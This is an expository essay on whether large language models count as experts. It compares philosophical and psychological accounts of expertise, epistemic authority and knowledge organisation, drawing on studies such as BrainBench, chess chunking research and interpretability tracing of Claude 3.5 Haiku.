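# Do large language models have expertise? Knowledge structure and self-monitoring compared with human experts

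## The dispute over whether language models are experts

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, the leading systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and answer doctoral-level science questions as well as specialists do. No system could do these things reliably when ChatGPT came out in 2022. Psychologists, philosophers and people who evaluate AI systems disagree about whether such results make a language model an expert. They disagree partly about what the models know, in what form they know it, and whether they can tell when they are wrong. They also disagree about what expertise requires, which two people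 may do even if they agree on every fact about a model.

Whether language models are experts affects how far people should rely on them. Most people who consult an expert cannot check the answer themselves, so they rely on assumptions about experts in general. They assume, for example, that a tax adviser who can handle a complicated merger also knows the filing deadline, and that she will speak up when a question is beyond her. These assumptions let a client trust her next answer on the basis of a credential or a few good answers. If language models hold their knowledge in a similar way and detect their errors about as well, users can reasonably trust them on the same basis. If not, a high exam score justifies much less trust, and users need another reason to trust the model, such as a measured error rate on the task at hand.

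In *Expert Thinking and AI (Part 2)* (2025), the cognitive psychologist Kaminske multiplied two of OpenAI's own figures, an error rate of 0.8% for its most accurate model and 200 million weekly users, to get a rough estimate of 1.6 million wrong or misleading answers a week. The estimate is only an illustration, because it assumes one question per user and both figures are now out of date. Kaminske also asks how a non-expert would know that they had received one of those answers, and that question remains whatever the exact number is.

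People who use models to produce work, not only to get advice, face the same difficulty. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe novices who produce expert-level work with AI without the usual years of training, and practitioners who must supervise and answer for work they could not do themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites early evidence of "automation bias", a tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

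### How a language model is made

A neural network consists of connected nodes arranged in layers, with a number, called a weight, on each connection. Training adjusts the weights step by step so as to reduce a measure of error. For a language model the task is prediction. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this probability as

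P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

and give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might put the highest probability on "be". To generate text, the model adds a likely token to the sequence and then repeats the calculation on the longer sequence. Most current models use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention updates the representation of each token with information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. This is how a model can connect "it" with "class" in the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy".

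Developers first run this training on a huge collection of text and code, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Nothing in the procedure requires the network to master the basics of a subject before the advanced parts, as a student usually must, and the case against model expertise relies heavily on this fact.

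Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on sample prompts paired with good responses and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it depends on whether the answer is correct, which is practical for tasks such as mathematics and coding. The two methods can reward different answers, because people may prefer an answer that is wrong.

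A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and gives a justification for each line. A reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, compares each with the clues, and chooses the coffee bean. Reasoning has improved results most clearly in mathematics, coding and science, though chains of thought can also be irrelevant or repetitive.

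Developers also connect models to other software. A chatbot may search the web or retrieve documents outside its training data, and an AI agent uses tools such as a browser and a memory store to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Most users therefore deal with a system that includes a model, as ChatGPT includes GPT-5. A system with search can supply a correct answer that the model alone would have missed, so a good answer from the system is not always evidence of what the model knows.

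Pre-training rewards a language model only for predicting tokens. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from this that predicting tokens is all the model does, and that it therefore cannot reason. They call this inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Millière and Buckner accept that training data and objectives plausibly constrain what a model can learn, but they argue that this is often not enough to settle what a particular model can do. In those cases, researchers have to study the trained model's behaviour and internal workings.

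### The exchange of 2024

Much of the current dispute about expertise took shape in the December 2024 issue of the *Journal of Applied Research in Memory and Cognition*. "Expert Thinking With Generative Chatbots", by Imundo and five colleagues, was the central target article, published together with other researchers' replies. According to Kaminske's *Expert Thinking and AI (Part 1)*, it explained how generative chatbots work and offered a framework for understanding how using them affects people's thinking.

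Imundo and colleagues began by sorting the characteristics of human experts into four groups: general, cognitive, social and physical. The general characteristic is that experts routinely perform exceptionally well in a specialised domain. The cognitive ones include a large store of knowledge, quick access to it, and a habit of sorting problems by their deep structure instead of their surface features. The social ones include knowing how to share knowledge with peers and taking responsibility for one's actions. The physical ones include using the body to solve problems, as when a physician examines a patient by touch. Imundo and colleagues then asked where a chatbot might support or replace an expert, and whether it would help or hinder learners who hope to become experts.

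Several of the replies focused on users. Garry, Henkel and Foster wrote about reality monitoring, the process by which people decide how real or true something is. According to Kaminske's summary of their commentary, chatbots seem more trustworthy than they should because they converse like a person, pause as though deliberating, and give precise, definite answers that people take as a sign of well-founded confidence. In *Understanding and Supporting Thinking and Learning With Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Agnoli and Rapp (2024) called for attention to how people perceive AI, how well they control it, and how good its output is.

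Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Generative Chatbots AIn’t Experts*, asked instead whether a chatbot is an expert at all. They thought the target article had largely overlooked how far chatbots and human experts differ in their cognitive and metacognitive capacities, metacognition being the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Set out as premises and a conclusion, their argument runs as follows:

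1. Expertise requires knowledge that is deep, efficiently structured, adaptive and intuitive.
2. The knowledge of language models is shallow and inflexible.
3. Experts detect errors in their own thinking and communicate to others how likely they are to be wrong.
4. Language models lack the capacities needed for this.
5. Therefore language models are not experts.

The claims about knowledge are based on an account of how people and language models learn. People learn in sequence, so it would be surprising to meet a pianist who could play a sonata but not a simple chord. People also fit what they learn into schemas, organised bodies of knowledge that link concepts, typical cases and procedures. The advanced parts of a schema depend on the basic ones, so someone who has never heard of insulin will struggle to understand diabetes. According to Cash and Oppenheimer, language models form associations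 that reflect how often words and phrases occur together, and these can include advanced material even when foundational links are missing.

They derive the other shortcomings from this one. A model with such gaps will fail at some easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones. It is unlikely to develop intuition, which in people comes from long use of well-connected knowledge, and it will do poorly on problems unlike those in its training data. They would therefore assess a model from the bottom up, and they quote Shlomi Sher's advice to look past the most complex things a system can do and focus on "the simplest things it can't do".

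Cash and Oppenheimer acknowledged that experts are often overconfident and sometimes judge worse than a simple algorithm would. But they argued that experts can notice problems by monitoring their own thinking. People monitor fluency, the felt ease of a mental operation, and an expert expects familiar work to feel easy. When it suddenly doesn't, the expert suspects that something is wrong. Cash and Oppenheimer knew of no evidence that chatbots experience anything of the kind, and thought it unlikely. They expected models to be good at judging difficulty from features of the task itself, such as knowing that longer anagrams are harder to solve, but doubted that a model could learn anything from how its own attempt had gone.

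If expertise requires both a certain kind of knowledge and the ability to catch one's own errors, a model that lacks either is not an expert, so anyone who calls a model an expert has to rebut both halves of this argument. Each half combines a factual claim about models with a less secure claim about what expertise requires. Cash and Oppenheimer make the knowledge requirement conditional on accepting deep, structural knowledge as a criterion of expertise, and they call error detection "one sign of expertise", which is weaker than a necessary condition. Their conclusion follows only if at least one of the two is necessary. Someone who thinks that only results count could therefore accept everything they report about chatbots and still reject the conclusion.

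They also limited their conclusion, writing that chatbots were not experts, "at least not in their current forms". They expected chatbots to soon pass the specific tests they cited, and thought it plausible that models would soon monitor themselves without a prompt from the user. In their closing line, they imagined chatbots one day telling psychologists that the psychologists are the ones who lack the skills of an expert.

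When Cash and Oppenheimer wrote, OpenAI had only recently released o1, an early reasoning model, which they mention in passing as a chatbot that "purportedly" spends more time thinking before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Cash and Oppenheimer's argument already allowed for impressive performance on hard problems, so this result does not refute it. But its factual premises describe systems that developers have since replaced, and evidence from 2023 or 2024 may not apply to their successors.

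### Other positions

Other participants define expertise differently. Some hold that a system that predicts accurately enough should have the standing of an expert and, in certain cases, authority over human judgement. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject that view because they hold that genuine expertise requires understanding, which they say AI systems lack. Collins and Thorne, in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, tie expertise to membership of a community. They argue that scientists build up much of the knowledge behind their judgements through conversations within closed groups, which language models do not or cannot currently take in.

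Models may instead have a different, uneven kind of expertise, with a mix of strengths and weaknesses that no human specialist would show. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, lean towards the idea of a different kind of expertise when they describe AI as a novel case in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" are not necessarily exclusive categories. They also separate expertise from trust. On their reading, philosophers who compare AI with human experts are trying to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority, meaning that its output can give a person good reason to believe something. They hold that this conclusion does not depend on AI being an expert.

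## What counts as expertise: performance, understanding or standing

Most definitions of expertise are of three kinds. Some are based only on results, some require knowledge or understanding, and some require recognised standing among the people who practise a field. In humans, these usually go together. A cardiologist who treats patients well normally also understands the heart and holds a post that other cardiologists respect, so the choice of definition rarely matters. It matters more for a language model, which may meet one definition but not the others.

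### Reliably superior performance

For the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, an expert is someone who reliably performs better than others on tasks representative of a domain, such as finding the best move in a chess position. In his blog post *Expertise*, the philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson cites a more exact definition from Ericsson and Charness (1994), in which experts are the people who perform in the top 1% of their domain.

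Neither version mentions understanding or the ability to explain. A model therefore qualifies if it consistently beats enough practitioners on enough of the tasks that matter in a field. But Ericsson also described expertise as mastery gained "through experience and instruction" (quoted by Orchard and Lodoen, 2026, in *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking*). Watson, in *Expertise and Cognition*, adds that Ericsson thought expert knowledge came only with a certain kind of training for performance, even in highly intellectual fields. If this is part of the definition, we have to decide whether pre-training and reinforcement learning count as experience. It seems more natural to read it as a finding about people, which would not exclude a system that reached the same level in another way.

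An early comparison between language models and working scientists shows what the performance account can and cannot establish. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench with 200 cases. Each case pairs the abstract of a recent article from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version that reports substantially different results but still reads coherently. The test-taker has to pick the original. The models did not answer in words. Luo and colleagues calculated how surprising each version was to the model, a quantity called perplexity, and counted the less surprising one as the model's choice. For a text of N tokens,

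perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁) )

so a text has low perplexity when the model gives high probability to each token in turn.

The 15 models averaged 81.4% correct and the 171 human participants averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Among the human answers in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item, accuracy was still only 66.2%. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered results, which suggests that they used the background and methods to predict the outcome.

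On the performance account, these models were experts at predicting neuroscience results, but this did not make them expert neuroscientists, because choosing between two abstracts is a small and unusual part of a neuroscientist's work. The human comparison group was also weaker than the word "expert" suggests, since about 40% of the human trials came from doctoral and predoctoral students. The items that were difficult also differed between the models and the people. The average correlation in item difficulty was 0.15 between a model and the human participants, compared with 0.75 between two models, so the models were probably not doing a faster version of what the neuroscientists did.

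The BrainBench models are now several generations old, and evaluators now test models on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR has found that the leading models' time horizon on software tasks doubles in a matter of months.

A longer horizon means that a model can do more of what a skilled programmer does, but by definition it still fails about half of the tasks at that length. To judge whether this is reliably superior performance, we need to know how often good programmers fail the same tasks. A good average can also hide changes in individual answers, and a client who asks one question cares more about that answer than about the average. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (Marinov, 2026)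 describes 2024 work by Zhuo and colleagues in which small changes of wording could substantially alter a model's answer to a particular question while its average score stayed stable.

### Knowledge, understanding and the ability to help

Philosophers have mostly defined experts by what they know. Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* sets out the most discussed definition, Alvin Goldman's, in two parts. The first describes what experts are for: someone is an expert in a domain if and only if they can help other people, especially laypeople, with problems in that domain that those people could not solve without the expert's knowledge or skill. The second describes what makes experts able to help: they have more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the domain than most people do, and the number of true beliefs is substantial in absolute terms.

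Chatbots do well on the first part, helping laypeople with problems, which is much of what people use them for. Croce thinks this is the wrong test. He defines an expert as someone who can contribute to the progress of a discipline by giving true answers to questions still in dispute. This standard is harder to meet for a system trained on what people have already written, though AI systems have proved mathematical results that had been open for decades.

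In *Experts*, Grundmann rejects both functions as definitions of expertise. Some experts cannot teach, and a largely incompetent person may still pass on a few useful truths. A logician who writes every proof in a private notation is an expert, but her discipline gains nothing from her. Mathematicians have helped biology make enormous progress without being expert biologists.

Grundmann then considers several definitions based on what is in the expert's mind. An expert needs both reliability and what Goldman calls power, the ability to produce a large number of true beliefs. Having more true beliefs than most people is not enough, because a gullible person may hold more true beliefs than a careful one, along with many more errors. Nor is it enough to have fewer false beliefs, since a person who never thinks about a subject makes no mistakes about it.

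Even that definition fails in a case Grundmann calls FREE RIDER. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his close friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who immediately answers any question he asks. Max can therefore form true beliefs on all kinds of mathematical questions and is almost never wrong. He is still not an expert, because he cannot do any complex mathematics himself. Requiring knowledge instead of true belief does not fix the definition, because Max gains knowledge from Andrew's answers.

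Requiring understanding does exclude Max. Understanding a domain means having a large body of connected knowledge about why things are as they are, which nobody acquires just by hearing the answers. But Grundmann thinks this requirement excludes too many people. His example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many complex problems without having proofs. On Grundmann's view, Ramanujan was an expert who did not understand why his solutions were correct. This view is open to challenge because it equates mathematical understanding with the ability to give proofs. Someone who repeatedly finds deep and correct results may understand a good deal that they cannot prove.

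Grundmann's own definition replaces understanding with evidence. At a given time, E is an expert in D if and only if

1. E has more evidence bearing on D than most people have,
2. E reasons from that evidence more reliably than most people would, and
3. E is, on this basis, sufficiently competent in D by an absolute standard.

The third condition explains why Franz Gall, who judged personality from the shape of the skull, was never an expert, however much more he knew about phrenology than his neighbours. The reference to a time explains why Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his own day but would not be one now.

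Nearly everything a language model learns in pre-training comes from what people have written, but the model is in Max's position only if it does nothing more than pass on their answers. Max cannot answer a question that Andrew has not answered for him. BrainBench used results that the models had apparently not seen, and a model that proves an open problem cannot be repeating an existing proof. These cases suggest that models do at least some reasoning of their own, which Grundmann's second condition requires, but they don't show that a model reasons in every domain where it gives good answers. A model could be an expert by Grundmann's definition in one field and only pass on other people's answers in another, and its answers to familiar questions would look much the same in both.

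A prior question is whether a language model has beliefs or knowledge at all. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people this question, including about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists. The paper appeared in October 2024, so the respondents were judging models that are now at least two years old.

| Question and answer | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
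|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? Yes | 11% | 34% |
| Do language models know things now? No | 54% | 31% |
| Could they know things in theory? Yes | 24% | 55% |
| Could they know things in theory? No | 33% | 21% |

With groups this small, a few people can change a percentage noticeably, but the gap between the professions is large. A general reluctance to credit non-humans with knowledge does not seem to explain it, because only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. Fierro and colleagues suggest that people disagree about models partly because they hold slightly different definitions of knowledge.

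They show how much the definition matters with an example from Llama 3, a small open model. Asked whether platypuses are mammals, it answered correctly, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which contradicts its first answer. If knowing a fact requires believing what follows from it and nothing that contradicts it, the model did not know that platypuses are mammals. If knowledge is justified true belief, it did know this, because when asked to explain step by step, it gave the correct defining features of mammals and noted that platypuses lack some of them. Many people would fail the stricter test on some subject, so it would be odd to apply it to models and not to human experts.

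### A recognised place in a community

Sociologists of science have approached expertise through the groups that practise it. According to Orchard and Lodoen, Harry Collins and Robert Evans say that becoming an expert takes both individual accomplishment and recognition by others. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise that a person can gain from joining a specialist community. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the community's work competently. Interactional expertise is fluency in its specialist language without the ability to do the work. Collins himself is an example of interactional expertise. He spent many years among physicists who search for gravitational waves and learned to discuss their research in depth, though he did not do the physics.

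Interactional expertise partly describes a language model, which can use a field's language but, in many fields, cannot do the physical work. On this account, however, a person gains such expertise through long conversation with practitioners, while a model learns mostly from text. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists form many judgements in conversations that never reach print, which implies that even a model's fluency may be incomplete. This objection has less force where the work itself consists of text or code, because the model can do the work and practitioners can inspect the results.

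Recognition is a poor test of competence on its own. Grundmann points out that charlatans can have a reputation for expertise they lack, and that some geniuses go unrecognised. But recognition makes it possible to hold experts to account, which competence alone does not. A doctor who gives reckless advice, for example, can lose her licence. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machines cannot answer for their outputs in this way, and that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

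Models cannot be held accountable for their advice, which is a good reason to want a responsible person behind it but a weaker reason to deny that the model is an expert. A surgeon who loses her licence over unpaid fees has lost the right to practise, but she is still as good at surgery as she was before. Accountability seems to belong to experts' social role, and a definition of expertise that includes it will exclude models whatever they can do.

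### Three test cases

Three imaginary candidates, each of which resembles a language model in some respect, count as experts under some of the definitions but not others. The first is an oracle that always gives the right answer but can never say why. The second is a brilliant practitioner who cannot teach or explain her work. The third is an untrained person who owns a perfect reference library and can quickly find any page in it.

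| Definition | Oracle | Practitioner who cannot teach | Person with the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably superior performance | Expert | Expert | Expert, if she may use the library |
| Ability to help laypeople | Expert | Not an expert, if helping means imparting knowledge | Expert on questions the library answers |
| Understanding | Not an expert | Expert, if she understands what she does | Not an expert |
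| Evidence and good reasoning | Depends on how it reaches its answers | Expert | Not an expert: evidence without the skill to reason from it |
| Recognised membership | Only if practitioners accept it | Expert | Not an expert |

The BrainBench models were much like the oracle, though less accurate. They gave a verdict through their probabilities and offered no reasons. A model that writes out an explanation does more than the oracle only if the explanation reflects how it reached the answer, rather than being a plausible justification composed afterwards.

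The practitioner is the hardest case for definitions of expertise based on helping others. Watson says in *Expertise and Society* that someone's playing well gives us little reason to expect her to be able to help others. Most people would still call her an expert. If they are right, a model's skill at explaining things to beginners, one of its most obvious strengths, would not make it an expert. That skill makes the model more useful and may make it look more expert than it is.

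Whether an untrained reader with a library can match a specialist depends on the question. The two may do equally well on a question that a book answers directly. The specialist does better when two books conflict, when the answer requires combining several books, or when the question rests on a mistake. A test meant to separate experts from good readers should contain mostly questions of this sort. Many professional exams do not, which is one reason why passing them is weaker evidence of expertise than it seems.

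### Experts and authorities

Much of the philosophical argument about AI concerns epistemic authority rather than expertise. An epistemic authority is a source that gives a particular person good reason to believe what it says. According to Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, an expert must both pass an absolute threshold of knowledge and be better than most people in the community. An authority need only be in a much better position than the person who defers to it, on that subject and at that time.

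An example from Croce shows that someone can be an authority for others without being an expert. Emma belongs to a closed community whose leader claims to cure illness with spiritual powers. She has read an introductory medical textbook. She is not a medical expert by any absolute standard, but she knows far more than her neighbours, and they would do well to take her word over the leader's. A language model could likewise be an authority for a patient but not for the patient's cardiologist, even when both ask it the same question and get the same answer. Most people who consult a chatbot outside their own field need to know only whether it is an authority for them, which is a much lower standard than expertise in the absolute sense.

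In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue that accuracy alone is not enough for an AI system to meet the higher standard. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities, and hold that AI systems lack both the necessary abilities and understanding. According to Marinov's summary, they allow AI only partial expertise, based on its ability to store and process large amounts of information and produce mostly correct statements. The Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice adds that AI, including language models, can have only "weak authority" in certain contexts.

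One can resist this by denying that expertise requires understanding, as Grundmann does with the case of Ramanujan, or by accepting the requirement and asking for evidence that models fail it. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini wrote mainly against claims based on the predictive accuracy of machine learning systems, and a system that only outputs predictions gives little sign of understanding. A model that explains a result, applies it to a new case and answers objections gives more. It might still lack understanding, but showing this would require finding tasks on which the model fails and a system that understood the subject would succeed.

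Rico Hauswald (2025) is more willing to treat language models as authorities. On the standard picture, an authority believes what she says and means to communicate it. Hauswald accepts that language models do neither, but thinks users stand to them in much the same relation as novices do to human authorities. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, lists the three responses Hauswald considers: deny that models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority. Hauswald changes the definition. He says a user defers to a model when she treats its outputs as signs that certain propositions are true, strong enough for her to believe them. Her deference is appropriate if the outputs are reliably connected to the truth.

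Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition is too broad. Tree rings reliably indicate a tree's age, so they would count as an epistemic authority too, and authority would mean nothing more than reliability. Hauswald could reply by adding a condition, for instance that an authority must respond to whatever people ask across a whole domain. This would separate tree rings, which indicate only age, from language models, which answer a great many questions. But a model would then have to be reliable across a whole domain, not just on one kind of question.

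Mizrahi's first objection is that language models may be "bullshit machines", systems that produce text without regard to whether it is true. If they are, he argues, their outputs do not deserve the respect due to an authority. But indifference to truth does not by itself make a source unreliable, since a thermometer gives accurate readings without any concern for truth. The argument therefore also needs the premise that text produced this way is too often wrong, which researchers can test for a given model and subject. His second objection is that models cannot take responsibility for their outputs, and the reply about the unlicensed surgeon applies to it as well.

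Bell objects on more practical grounds that redefining authority does not help a user choose between two AI systems that disagree. To choose, a user needs the evidence that people use to choose between human experts, such as track records, agreement among sources, and signs of bias or interest. Bell proposes reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers where the similarities are relevant, without claiming that they are.

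Even a genuine authority leaves open how much weight its word should carry. On one view, its verdict should replace the user's own reasons, because mixing them in would only lower her accuracy. Lange rejects this for AI. He thinks users should count a model's output as one reason among others, and he names four conditions under which they should hold back:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
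- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable source disagrees;
- the user has relevant evidence that the system has probably not considered.

Otherwise they should defer. The advice is sensible but hard for laypeople to follow, because they usually cannot tell where a chatbot's validated domain ends. A human specialist's job title gives them at least a rough idea of the limits of that person's expertise.

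### Which system is the candidate

People who ask whether a language model has expertise often have different systems in mind. BrainBench tested models alone, using the probabilities they assigned to text, whereas most users deal with a model connected to other tools. A model with search has some of the advantages of the person with the library, and like her it should not get credit for understanding an answer it only found.

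Giving a model documents can also keep it from using knowledge it learned in training. Marinov reports a study in which Cheng and colleagues (2025) first checked that a model could answer a question from its training, then gave it additional text. On questions that needed specific scientific knowledge, the models failed to use knowledge they had already demonstrated in more than 60% of cases. This happened even when the new text did not contradict that knowledge. Human experts can also be misled by what they read, but an expert who stopped using her knowledge of her field when she consulted a text would soon lose her reputation. A test of the model alone may therefore overstate, as well as understate, how well the model will perform with tools.

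The candidate for expertise may also be a person and an AI system together. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini hold that someone who successfully appropriates an AI system forms a hybrid agent with it, and that this agent can be both an expert and an authority. They think questions about trust in AI should be about this hybrid. Their proposal fits the way many professionals work, and it brings a responsible person back into the account.

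Much depends on what counts as successful appropriation. Max and Andrew together answer mathematical questions superbly, but Max only asks the questions. If a novice with a good model counts as a hybrid expert, so should this pair, even though all the expertise is Andrew's. To be more than a messenger, the person has to add something, such as choosing the right question, supplying facts about the case that the model lacks, or recognising a wrong answer. A physician who uses a model may do all of these. The novices Rousse and Scapini describe, who produce expert-level work without the usual training, are less likely to recognise a wrong answer, so in their case any expertise has to come mostly from the model.

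## How knowledge is organised in experts and in language models

Two people can know the same facts about a subject and differ greatly in how well they use them. Psychologists attribute much of the difference to how each person organises the facts in memory. Cash and Oppenheimer use this research to argue that language models have many of an expert's facts but don't organise them as an expert does. They call chatbots' knowledge "purely associative", as when a chatbot connects monkeys with bananas.

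### Chunks in chess

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (English edition 1965, first published in 1946), he reported that grandmasters chose better moves than good club players but did not look much further ahead or consider many more options. The two groups differed more in what they took in at a glance. De Groot showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. The strongest players put back more than 90% of the pieces, and the weakest about half.

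William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. After five seconds with a middle-game position of about 25 pieces, the master replaced about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. As a control, Chase and Simon also tested the players on boards with the pieces placed at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players replaced only a few pieces. A better general memory would have helped the master on the random boards too, so his advantage must have come from knowing the patterns that occur in real games.

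Chase and Simon called these patterns chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person stores and recalls as one unit, such as a castled king and the pawns in front of it. People can hold only a few items in mind at a time, but each item may be a chunk. Chase and Simon found the boundaries between chunks by timing the players. Pieces a player put down in quick succession usually defended one another, stood side by side or shared a colour. Pieces placed more than two seconds apart had few such relations, so a long pause probably meant the player was retrieving a new chunk. Simon later estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of chunks.

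The study had only three players, and later work corrected one detail. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled a number of experiments and found that stronger players also had a small advantage on random boards. The theory can accommodate this, because a random board will contain a few familiar patterns by chance.

Chunks are specific to their material. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student, S.F., who practised repeating strings of digits. After about 230 hours of practice over 20 months, his span had risen from 7 digits to almost 80. S.F., a keen runner, did this largely by recoding groups of digits as race times. When the researchers gave him letters, his span fell back to about six.

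### Sorting problems by principle

Chunks help explain how an expert recognises a situation. Psychologists use schemas to explain how she knows what to do about it. A schema links a type of problem to the concepts and procedures that solve it.

The classic evidence comes from *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), by Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser. They asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just taken a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without solving any. The undergraduates grouped problems that mentioned the same objects, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped problems that could be solved with the same principle, such as conservation of energy, even when one was about a spring and another about a slope. Both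 groups made between eight and nine categories on average, so the doctoral students were not simply drawing finer distinctions. The doctoral students also took longer, about 45 seconds a problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

Textbook problems often pair the same objects with the same principles, so Chi and colleagues also wrote problems that paired the same objects with different principles. A novice still sorted the problems by object, while an expert sorted them by principle. In their explanation, the expert's schema for a principle includes the conditions under which it applies. The novice may be able to state the principle just as well, but she has stored mostly angles, surfaces and masses under "inclined plane". Stating a principle correctly is therefore poor evidence that a person or a model has a schema for it.

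Researchers disagree about how people acquire this organisation. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) stressed deliberate practice, effortful work on exercises designed to improve particular weaknesses, usually under a teacher and with immediate feedback. By the age of 18, the best violinists at a Berlin academy had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours, compared with 5,301 hours for good violinists and 3,420 hours for those training as music teachers. On Ericsson's view, such practice, unlike mere repetition, builds the mental representations that let a performer plan ahead and hear her own mistakes.

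Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) pooled 88 studies and found a smaller role for deliberate practice. It accounted for 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sport, 4% in education and less than 1% in the professions. Ericsson objected that many of the studies had counted activities that did not meet his definition. Macnamara and colleagues suggested that the figure for the professions might be low because deliberate practice is hard to define there. Even so, something other than practice must account for a good part of the difference between strong and weak chess players.

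Psychologists disagree about how much deliberate practice explains human expertise, so a model's lack of such practice is weak evidence about what it has learned. Pre-training looks nothing like a violinist's education, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards resembles deliberate practice in some ways, since the model attempts a problem, gets immediate feedback and changes in response.

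### Tracing a fact through a model

A system that held only word associations could complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The words "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often occur together, so the first two might lead straight to the third. A system with organised knowledge could reach the same answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then looking up the capital of Texas.

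Interpretability research tries to find such steps. In Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers traced them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company had released in October 2024. Their method has roughly three stages:

1. A model's neurons each produce a number, called an activation, for a given input, and many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. So the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, with 30 million "features" in place of neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many match a concept that people can recognise, such as Texas.
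2. For a given prompt, they traced which active features strengthened or weakened which others, and drew the result as a graph leading from the prompt to the answer.
3. The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, they turned features up or down in the real model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

For the Dallas prompt, the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Turning down the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" cannot explain this result, because the word "Dallas" was still in the prompt. The graph also contained such a direct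 link, so the model was using both routes at once.

A medical example comes closer to professional expertise. In the prompt, the researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain on the upper right side of her abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which one other symptom to ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous pregnancy condition. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but the model's features for it were active. Pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features in turn activated features for further symptoms of the disease. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a reasonable alternative diagnosis, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking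 about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

This looks much like a schema, because a category that the case never names links the findings to the next question. But that was a textbook case, and the model's reasoning was less clear in another, about a man with swollen ankles who had become tired and breathless over a month. The model proposed asking about chest pain, which is a good question, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under the possible diagnoses. They say the model often seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

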